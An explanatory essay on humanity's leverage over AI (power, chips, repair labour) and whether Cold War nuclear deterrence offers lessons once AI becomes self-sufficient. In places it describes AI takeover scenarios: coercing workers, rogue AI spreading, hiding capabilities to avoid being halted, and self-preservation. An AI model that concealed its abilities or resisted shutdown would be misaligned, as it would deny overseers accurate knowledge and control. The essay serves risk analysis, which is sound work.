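# Losing humanity's leverage over AI: whether it could be regained, and what using it would cost

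## What leverage do people have over AI, and what would it mean to lose it?

Leverage is the ability to influence another party by withholding what it needs or by penalising it. People have leverage over artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. Chatbots and coding agents run on specialised chips in data centres, which stop working if they lose electricity, spare parts or technicians. Researchers disagree about how long this dependence will last. They have also begun to ask whether people could regain their leverage after losing it, and what they would have to give up to use it while they still have it.

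### What AI systems need from people

AI's most immediate need is electricity. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which expects the figure to reach about 950 by 2030. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres took about 1.7% of the total, and AI took only part of that. People run the power plants and the grid that supply this electricity. Because grid connections come slowly, some American developers are building gas plants on site. A data centre with its own plant doesn't depend on the local utility, but it still depends on the people who make the turbines and deliver the gas.

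If people stopped repairing the hardware that AI runs on, the effects would build up over months. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience training AI models on GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI. When one job uses 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every 18 minutes. On a smaller job with 32,000 GPUs, hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Software often dealt with these by removing the faulty server and restarting the job. Faults that silently corrupted the numbers were harder to deal with. Engineers traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days.

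Software can take a faulty server out of service, but a person still has to fix it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month that IBM reported in its own AI clusters, and many of those failures needed a repair by the vendor. If every failure were permanent and nobody made repairs, a cluster would lose between a fifth and almost half of its machines in a year. Some faults clear with a restart, so the real decline would be slower. New data centres need even more workers. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says industry leaders increasingly regard skilled labour, including electricians, pipefitters and welders, as a constraint on a par with chips and power.

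The supply of new chips matters over years, because a GPU lasts about five to seven years. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, and TSMC makes almost all of them in Taiwan (Van de Graaf, *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*, 2025). Other stages of production also depend on very few companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and a handful of Korean and American firms that supply the fast memory. The supply chain also depends on mines, refineries and shipping. Data centres could use more than half a million tonnes of copper a year by 2030, and China refines 80–90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths.

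Leverage over AI would belong first to the firms and governments that control something AI cannot get elsewhere, rather than to humanity as a whole. Those who control a supply can also use it against other people, as China did against other countries when it restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023.

### Withholding and imposing costs

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, separates two sources of leverage. People can withhold what AI needs, as a utility would by cutting off a data centre, or they can harm it, for example by destroying equipment. The IEA notes that combatants have already targeted data centres in war zones, though as part of conflicts between people. Both kinds of leverage can work if AI systems behave like agents with aims, which may differ from those their developers intended. Neither requires negotiation or a view about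 whether AI has an inner life. If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the leverage is over whoever controls it.

The difference matters because withholding works only during the dependence period, when AI systems cannot keep running and growing without people. That period ends with a lapse, the point at which AI no longer needs what people supply. The power to impose costs could outlast the lapse, but Mohseni measures those costs against what the AI can produce, so the same damage counts for less against a more productive system. He therefore advises people to preserve their ability to impose costs, and to monitor AI's dependence on them as well as its capabilities.

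### AI that could do without people

In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined what it would mean for AI to stop depending on people. Self-sufficient AI is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". No AI can do this today. The systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

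Cotra's definition covers what machines actually do as well as what they could do. An AI that can run a power plant does not count as self-sufficient if people still maintain the plant and no robots can take over. She also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs at various stages, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

Cotra regards full self-sufficiency as a late milestone and thinks that weaker ones will matter more for policy. One that came up in her debate with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, is an AI economy that still needs perhaps a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces so that AI can direct them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, both expect AI to get by with directed workers years before it can manage with none, and Lee puts the gap at a decade or more. He thought such an economy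 would need tens of millions of people, because even if a robot does 99% of a job, somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, or up a particular telephone pole, for the remaining 1%. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions now. Neither had a count to go on, and she would like someone to map the whole production chain and track the number as it falls.

Cotra defined the steps in a later post in Planned Obsolescence by asking what would happen to AI production, from chip plants to power stations, if people stopped working in it. At "adequacy", machines alone could still produce something, however little. At "parity", removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Bare self-sufficiency is close to adequacy.

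### How soon

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median date for parity in AI production as mid-2032, and expects a similar milestone, which also includes winning wars, in late 2034. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never comes.

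Cotra's main reason is that she expects robots to become general, as language models did. Developers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with different methods, but later training on very broad material produced coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She thinks physical work will follow because humanoid robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies. She also points to commercial pressure. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anyone who automates scarce labor in chip plants stands to profit. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

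Data centre owners are already responding to this pressure. Meta is testing robots in Iowa and Ohio that swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware (TechRepublic, *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*, 2026). The robots still need human supervision, and Techstrong IT notes that their speed and battery life are limited. Microsoft researchers say their goal is "self-maintaining datacenters".

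Lee's doubts come from reporting on robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects the cost of upkeep is the reason. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is uneconomical, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. He would allow ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He also stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replied that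 companies will train AI on that know-how because it is profitable to do so, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

Manufacturing figures help with one part of this dispute. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that makers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, though most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity because they do little useful work. If robots became able to do most manual jobs and demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider annual output of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, with precision gears as the tightest constraint. At 10 million a year, making a hundred million robots would take ten years even with no further growth, which falls within Lee's range. Scale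 can therefore explain only part of a fifty-year median. The rest has to come from tacit knowledge and the time it takes to make robots capable and durable, which production figures do not settle.

### What dependence protects against

An AI that killed everyone today would also destroy its own supply chain. AI Impacts, a research group, made this argument in reply to a scenario from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which losing a conflict with a powerful AI is as deadly as everybody on Earth dying in the same second. The AI would not win such a conflict either, because the grid would fail without operators and spare parts, the GPUs would wear out, and the engineers who knew how to make new ones would be dead.

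AI Impacts grants that a sufficiently capable AI might be able to rebuild all this alone, but it would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people could notice, because an AI that makes chips or maintains its own grid is much easier to spot than one that conceals its aims. It might instead persuade or enslave the workers it needed until it had learned their skills, but those workers are numerous and live all over the world. The fear that an AI would kill everyone depends on its having long-term goals, and an AI with such goals has a reason to avoid its own destruction. AI Impacts adds that it might still accept destruction, since people do sometimes commit murder and then suicide.

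One reader replied that the post overstates the obstacles, because its author never tried to solve them as a determined AI would. The point about practice has certainly weakened. Robots are now learning data centre repair in trials that their owners arranged and are paying for, so an AI would not have to practise it in secret.

The argument is also about extinction, but people could lose control in other ways. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and hold it firmly while still depending on people for important physical tasks. She told Lee that once they needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Everyone else would then have little to withhold, so most people could lose their leverage well before AI became self-sufficient.

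### Losing influence and being harmed

Losing leverage over AI means losing influence, which is not by itself a harm. Mohseni, who is pessimistic about relying on AI's need for people, accepts this. If an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, it may leave them alone with what they had before. They lose if it competes with them for land, energy and materials, which it could do without violence by outbidding them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still overrule it, replace it or revise the arrangement.

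Losing leverage over AI is serious because the loss may be permanent. The United States survived losing its atomic monopoly in 1949. Deterrence followed, in which a credible threat of unacceptable harm in return prevents an attack, and much later the United States and the Soviet Union reached rough parity. By contrast, people might never regain leverage over AI once it could sustain itself.

The second asymmetry in people's position affects how they can use their leverage while AI still depends on them. People increasingly depend on AI too, so they would hurt themselves by cutting off its power, chips or labour. Sienicki and Sienicki count this among the reasons why an off switch may not be enough.

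## What followed when the United States lost its atomic monopoly?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American spy planes detected radioactivity from the blast, and the public learned of the test on 23 September from the *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949). The US government had expected its monopoly to last longer. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, CIA estimates from 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as a possible one.

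The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, but this doesn't prove that a power can safely lose a decisive advantage. The United States survived the loss under particular conditions, and its president thought at one point that nuclear war might be as likely as not.

### A monopoly lost and a lead kept

When the United States lost its monopoly in 1949, it had about two hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had one. Writers often wrongly treat this as the beginning of parity. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, for example, says the monopoly lasted roughly four years "before Soviet scientists achieved parity". The figures below come from a series that Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen compiled, as reproduced in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

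| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US warheads for each Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 150 | 14 |
| 1962 | 27,387 | 3,322 | 8.2 |
| 1970 | 26,662 | 11,643 | 2.3 |
| 1977 | 25,722 | 23,044 | 1.1 |
| 1978 | 24,826 | 25,393 | 0.98 |

Official American counts are somewhat lower. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* gives 170 warheads for 1949, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021) gives 25,540 for 1962 and 24,418 for 1978. The Soviet figures are estimates. According to Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997), the Soviet Union published virtually nothing about its forces, and American agencies disagreed about them. Still, on either American count, the United States had about eight warheads for every Soviet one in 1962,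 thirteen years after it lost the monopoly.

The date of parity depends on the measure. The Soviet Union matched the United States in total warheads in 1978. But in strategic warheads, the long-range weapons that each side aimed at the other's homeland, the Pentagon's figures still showed an American lead of 9,000 to 7,000 at the start of 1981. The total explosive power of the Soviet arsenal was considerably higher than that of the American arsenal in the later part of the Cold War, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997). None of these measures puts parity near 1949. Ten years after the Soviet test, Wohlstetter and Rowen's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) still described parity in well-protected missiles as a possibility to prepare for.

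### What officials and scientists expected

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the development of the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the atomic bomb, and a review of what it would mean for American strategy. Paul Nitze, the head of policy planning at the State Department, played the leading part in the review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. His group finished its secret report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, that April.

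Nitze's group thought the monopoly had given the United States less leverage than people generally believed. American bombers could seriously damage Soviet industry, but the group doubted that even a completely successful attack would make the Soviet Union ask for terms or stop its armies from occupying Western Europe.

The group was far more worried about the years ahead. Intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. Planners guessed that about half the bombs the Soviet Union sent would reach their targets, so 200 bombs meant about 100 explosions, enough to damage the United States seriously. The National Security Council paper therefore describes the day the Soviet stockpile would reach 200 as a "critical date".

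Nitze's group thought that two large atomic forces might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war". Surprise would be a very great advantage in the first phase of an atomic war, and a police state could prepare an attack in secret more easily than a democracy. If Soviet leaders believed that a sudden attack would wipe out America's atomic superiority, they might be tempted to launch one. For the moment, the group thought American bombs were probably enough to deter a direct attack, and that Soviet leaders probably did not intend one.

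The forecast of the stockpile's size was fairly accurate. Norris and Kristensen put the Soviet stockpile at 150 in 1954, three-quarters of what the agencies had expected. The means of delivery came later. Norris and Cochran list no Soviet intercontinental bombers before 1956, when there were about 40, which could carry about 120 bombs. In 1954 the Soviet Union could have reached most of the United States only by sending shorter-range aircraft on one-way flights. Nitze's group had also feared what would happen if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first, but it didn't, and both countries had the weapon by 1953, according to Vaynman and Williams (2005).

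The surprise attack never came, but this does not show that the warning was wrong. Nitze's group was describing what might happen if the United States kept to the defences it had already planned, and it recommended a large build-up instead. The United States then built up its forces, and its stockpile rose from 369 warheads in 1950 to more than 20,000 in 1960. Soviet leaders may never have intended to attack, or the extra forces may have deterred them.

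Many scientists were more hopeful. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, compared the two powers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. In a 1956 book, the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had worked on military operations during the war, observed that most people already believed strategic air power had abolished global war. If they were right, he wrote, the West's urgent problem was to work out how little effort would keep it abolished.

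Blackett's optimism about the outcome has held up so far, but part of his reasoning proved wrong within two years. He thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. By 1958 it was common knowledge that these missiles would carry hydrogen bombs. An attacker could use them to hit bomber bases with very little warning, so Blackett's calculations of how many bombers would survive no longer held.

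### Why deterrence was not automatic

That criticism of Blackett comes from *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He thought that Blackett, Oppenheimer and most Western leaders had misunderstood what deters an attack. They counted the weapons each side had before a war, but he argued that deterrence depends on how many weapons a country could still use to strike back after being hit.

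The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and a missile for each, ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed all ten bombs would arrive. Even with the ten bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, he put the chance that any would survive an attack of that size at about one in a million.

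A retaliatory force also had to do more than survive the attack. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles. In peacetime, the force had to operate at a bearable cost and without accidents or dangerous false alarms. Once attacked, it had to survive, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. If each weapon had an 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of the force would clear them all.

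The American bomber force of 1958 was more exposed than the public realised. The columnist Joseph Alsop believed that an attacker would have to hit at least 400 American bomber bases in the NATO countries alone, almost simultaneously. Wohlstetter replied that this was more than ten times the real number. The average bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4% of the time, and sometimes without bombs, though many people believed that a third of the bombers were in the air and ready for combat at any moment. Spreading the bombers over more bases would help for a while, but each new base would cost the United States much more than the Soviet Union would spend on the extra missile needed to destroy it.

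Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence in the 1960s was achievable but would take "sustained intelligent effort". The weapons that eventually secured it were only just entering service. According to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, the United States had six intercontinental missiles in 1959 and none on submarines. By 1962 it had 213 on land and 151 on submarines, where an attacker would struggle to find them.

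Both countries also kept many of their weapons ready to launch before an attack could destroy them. Norris and Cochran report that the United States kept about two-thirds of its operational strategic forces on alert, including almost all its land-based missiles and 30% of its bombers. The alert bombers carried as many bombs as possible so that few bombs would be lost on the ground. The Soviet Union kept its bombers off alert and only 15–20% of its missile submarines at sea, but more than 80% of its land-based missiles could be launched within minutes.

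### Four conditions of survival

Four conditions help explain how the United States survived the loss of its atomic monopoly. It kept its own arsenal, each side became able to destroy the other, neither needed to eliminate the other to get what it wanted, and there was time to negotiate. These conditions arose in a rivalry between two states and may not hold for AI.

Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, the United States was no longer the only country that could make an atomic threat, but it still had its stockpile and could still make one. It also had the means to build more weapons. According to National Security Council figures for 1949, American economic output was $250 billion and Soviet output was $65 billion. The American stockpile kept growing until 1967, when it peaked at 31,255 warheads by NNSA's count.

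The two sides did not gain the ability to destroy each other at the same time. In 1950 the Soviet Union had about five bombs and could not have answered an American atomic attack in kind. But the American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that Soviet armies could immediately overrun all of Western Europe, except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. Soviet ground forces therefore gave American leaders a reason for caution for several years before Soviet bombs did.

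Officials in 1950 were least sure that the two countries could live side by side. Nitze's group thought Soviet leaders could not tolerate free societies and saw no reason to expect them to hold back if they could bring the United States down with one blow. But it also described them as cautious, seeking the greatest gains at the smallest risk, often through subversion and political pressure. American policy was to reduce Soviet power and change Soviet behaviour "by methods short of war". Each government would have liked the other to disappear, but each had its own territory, food and industry and could carry on even if its rival survived. Each therefore had much more to lose by attacking than a government that expected to perish unless it destroyed its rival, and this gave the threat of retaliation its force.

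Negotiation needed time because the early attempts failed. The United States tried to negotiate international control of atomic energy while it still had the monopoly, but in May 1948 the United Nations commission running the talks reported that it could not reach agreement. Nitze's group saw no hope of an effective plan until Soviet policy changed. It advised the government to build up its strength first, and expected talks on particular issues "as the area of possible agreement widens".

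The first treaty limits on strategic weapons came in 1972, 23 years after the Soviet test. Nitze himself became a negotiator. *Containing the Atom* describes how he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise while sitting on a fallen tree. Their governments did not accept it, but later agreements brought large cuts. By 2020 the American stockpile was 88% below its peak.

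A single history cannot show which of these conditions were necessary, because for much of the Cold War all four held at once.

### Safe or lucky?

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for almost two weeks the two governments were close to war. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). This was an impression rather than a calculation, but few people knew more about the crisis. The United States faced this danger even though it had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

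The absence of nuclear war since 1949 proves little about how high the risk has been. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, and each year is independent of the others, the probability of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 77 years from 1949 to 2026, that probability is 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%, if the yearly chance is 1%, and about 10% if it is 3%.

The peaceful record is still evidence about the yearly risk of nuclear war. It is nearly five times as likely if the risk is 1% a year as if it is 3%, so it should move people towards the lower figure. If the risk is above about 3.8%, the chance of such a long peace is less than one in twenty. But the record barely helps to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, which would have produced 77 peaceful years 93% of the time. Over the next hundred years, a yearly risk of 1% would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war, while a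 risk of 0.1% would mean a 10% chance.

The real risk varied, and it must have been much higher in October 1962 than in most other months. If Kennedy's estimate was right, the Cuban crisis alone carried as much risk as a constant yearly chance of between 0.5% and 0.9% would over all 77 years.

People who credit deterrence for the peace object that this reasoning treats war as a matter of chance, when leaders decide whether to fight and knew what a nuclear war would do to their own countries. The case for deterrence, as presented in TIME, is that the stakes of retaliation discouraged each side from striking first and so prevented catastrophic conflict for decades. On this view, deterrence worked in the Cuban crisis. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war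 may also have been too high, because the fear behind it pushed both men towards a settlement.

This is a good reply about deliberate attack. It is also compatible with the calculation, since *p* is the risk that remains despite deterrence, and deterrence may be why it was not far higher. But fear of retaliation protects less against a war that starts by mistake. Nitze's group had warned in the National Security Council paper of a continuing danger that one side would misjudge the other. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted the system more would have passed the warning up to leaders who had only minutes to respond.

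Some measures that make deterrence work also make accidents more dangerous. Wohlstetter acknowledged that keeping more armed bombers in the air would protect them from surprise attack but increase the hazard of an accident. The same is true of missiles on alert. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimated in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the United States and Russia still had roughly 1,800 warheads on missiles that could launch within 5 to 15 minutes of an order. Missiles that can launch this quickly are hard to destroy on the ground, but their owners have very little time to check whether a warning is real.

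## Would losing leverage over AI lead to a similar balance?

When the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States lost its monopoly, but its own bombs still worked. People would lose more if AI became self-sufficient. A utility could still cut off a data centre's power, but the AI would have its own power plants, so the threat would achieve nothing.

People would still have the other kind of leverage, the ability to do damage. States would keep their armed forces, and an AI economy would have buildings that those forces could destroy. That might support a balance like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. But during the Cold War, each country kept its arsenal and could destroy the other, neither had to eliminate the other to get what it wanted, and they had time to negotiate.

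### Would people's weapons still work?

Unlike the Soviet bomb, which left American bombs usable, a very capable AI might interfere with people's weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure that this would work. They write about a country that gets such an AI before its rivals, but an AI acting for itself would face the same engineering problems. Nuclear bombs are old technology, and their missiles can run on technology that 1950s engineers would recognise. Nobody can hack the weapons directly, because they are not on a network. The United States also spreads them across land-based missiles, bombers and submarines,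 and seawater limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries. Goldstein and Salib think the systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable.

Wohlstetter's point that deterrence depends on what survives an attack applies here too. If an AI cut each weapon's chance of clearing each of his five wartime hurdles from 80% to 50%, the share that cleared all five would fall from about a third to about 3%. That would still be more than a hundred warheads from the American stockpile of 2020. But this calculation assumes that weapons fail independently, and an AI that blocked the order to retaliate would stop them all at once.

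Governments could respond by letting more people order a launch, or by building systems that retaliate automatically if the leadership is killed. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would substantially raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. Better weapons would take a long time to develop. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, write that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation so that no single breakthrough defeats them all, but acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

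### Could each side destroy the other?

The argument for deterrence after a lapse starts from the heavy industry that a self-sufficient AI would probably need. Power plants, chip factories and data centres are large, expensive and immobile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the cost of a leading project to several hundred billion dollars. They discuss data centres owned by governments and companies, but an AI would have the same difficulty defending its own.

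An AI with no concern for people might still respond to threats against these sites. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that wants zinc belonging to people and can either buy it or steal it. The AI gains more by stealing than by buying if people do nothing, but less if they punish it. If punishing a theft would cost people less than the theft, they will do it, and the AI, expecting this, buys. If punishment would cost them more, they will accept the loss, and the AI steals.

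After a lapse, punishing AI could easily do people more harm than holding back. People and AI might use the same power grid, and chip factories would supply hospitals and banks as well as data centres. A large nuclear attack could also damage the climate and ruin harvests, which would hurt people far more than machines, since machines don't need food.

Nuclear threats are believable only when the stakes are very high. Goldstein and Salib note that the United States could not credibly threaten a nuclear strike over Russia's invasion of Ukraine because Americans had too little at stake to risk a counterstrike. An AI that bought up land and power stations a few at a time might never do anything that people considered worth a war.

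Threats also weaken as an AI economy grows. If it doubles every year, destroying half of it sets it back by one year, and destroying 90% sets it back by a little over three. This assumes that what survives can regrow. Destroying the only factory that made some vital component would do much more harm, so the AI would want a second one elsewhere. Cotra and Lee also discussed a route to self-sufficiency that might need fewer large sites, in which AI directs laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra didn't think the chance of this was very low, while Lee thought it might take decades.

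It may not be clear whom to threaten. A would-be attacker has less to fear if its victims cannot tell who attacked them, and Generous and colleagues list this among the ways AI could make deterrence fail. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials in that position could not threaten retaliation until they knew whether the agents were working for a government, for criminals or for nobody.

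Even if people identified the attackers, they might have no leader who could accept terms for all of them. Goldstein (2025) observes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems could fight people without first forming a government, much as guerrillas do. A threat that restrained one group of AIs might have no effect on another.

### Emergency responses to a rogue AI

In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a dangerous AI had spread around the world. The options are to disable electronics over very large areas, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI tools against the rogue system. He supposes that such an AI might survive without human maintainers, so his scenario would take place after humanity's leverage had lapsed.

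Vermeer found that none of these options was likely to be reliable. Disabling electronics or shutting down the internet would badly damage services people need, and disabling electronics could also lead to nuclear war. The specialised AI tools would be more precise, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too. He concluded that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is most important.

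These findings are about defeating an AI, which is harder than deterring one, because a threat can deter without being able to destroy its target. Vermeer deliberately left out deterrence, coercion and persuasion, as well as local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy. His results still matter for deterrence, because a response that would probably fail and would cripple the people who ordered it makes a weak threat.

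### Would an AI want people gone?

The American and Soviet governments could each coexist with the other, and a self-sufficient AI could coexist with people if its goals left room for them. But if it held back only because people could hurt it, it would do better without them, as Mohseni notes. An AI that got rid of people during the dependence period would lose its suppliers, while one that did so after a lapse would lose only a source of danger. This does not rule out a balance, since each government in the Cold War would also have preferred the other to disappear. But it does mean the balance might last only as long as people's weapons remained effective.

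Measures that keep those weapons effective could provoke a conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. People would fear that AI was becoming more powerful than them, and AI would anticipate that people might try to shut it down. Mohseni's advice to preserve the ability to harm AI's interests is sensible for people, but an AI could reasonably see it as preparation for an attack.

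Thompson is more optimistic and thinks an AI too strong to punish might still want people to be productive. If several AIs competed and people could move between them, an AI that took too much would drive away its source of income. An AI that had no rivals but cared about the future would have a reason to leave people enough to keep producing, as a far-sighted dictator does. Even an AI with no long-term interest in people might pay them in advance, because it cannot steal goods they have not yet made. In his account, the worst outcome occurs only if people have no credible sanctions and nowhere else to go, and the AI cares only about the short term.

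Thompson's reasons for restraint work only if people produce something that the AI wants and can't get more easily by other means. That is plausible during the dependence period. A self-sufficient AI could run the zinc mine itself, and might get more zinc that way than by trading with the owners or taxing them. Thompson shows that great strength and indifference to people do not by themselves lead to catastrophe, but his argument is much less reassuring about an AI that has no use for human labour.

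### Would there be time to negotiate?

The United States and the Soviet Union took 23 years to agree on their first limits on strategic weapons, and neither became strong enough in that time to ignore the other. Goldstein expects AI to gain power much less smoothly. More computing power and data can produce sudden jumps in ability, and AI systems may also improve themselves. An agreement that suited both humans and an AI might therefore no longer suit the AI a year later.

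Physical self-sufficiency would probably take longer to achieve, because software can improve in days but mines, chip factories and robots take years to build. People could also watch the construction. This is the best reason to expect some time for talks, but people would have difficulty knowing how much time was left. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are, and people might also misjudge the AI's abilities. An AI that expected people to halt it for being too capable would have a reason to appear less capable. Mohseni finds that this is true even of an AI whose goals are good for people, if it values continuing to operate.

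Goldstein also doubts that people and AI could easily agree on limits to a conflict. Human enemies can agree to spare cities and civilians, respect a border or treat prisoners well, partly because both sides have these things. AI systems might have none of them. Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI systems physical territory. This would create a border both sides could recognise, and might strengthen deterrence by giving AI systems something in a known place that they did not want to lose. His other proposals include capping increases in AI capabilities and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions.

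### States that deter other states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, governments deter each other because if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would have a motive either way, since the state could use an AI it controlled against them, and an AI it couldn't control would endanger everybody.

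The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open attacks on data centres if that failed. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are much easier to disrupt than to protect. They want governments to make the standoff stable by agreeing on what each level of response means, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

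MAIM avoids several of the problems with deterring an AI because it aims to deter governments. A government has a population and an economy to protect, and its leaders can order a project to stop. The data centres are in known places and people run them. If MAIM worked, it could delay self-sufficient AI and give people more time to use the leverage they have. But it would not deter an AI that had already escaped its government's control, since that government could no longer order it to stop.

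MAIM might also make such an AI more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state threatened this way would want AI that could prevail against a powerful adversary, and might train its systems to seek power. The paper concedes that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to the danger. It also points out that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much deterrence is enough.

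### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons usually concern rivalry between countries. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rehman (2025) finds the comparison partly useful. He accepts that superintelligent AI, like the atomic bomb, could be a great scientific achievement that endangers humanity and forces strategists to reconsider their basic assumptions. He also thinks Cold War writing on escalation and mutual vulnerability is still the richest source of ideas about such problems, if read critically.

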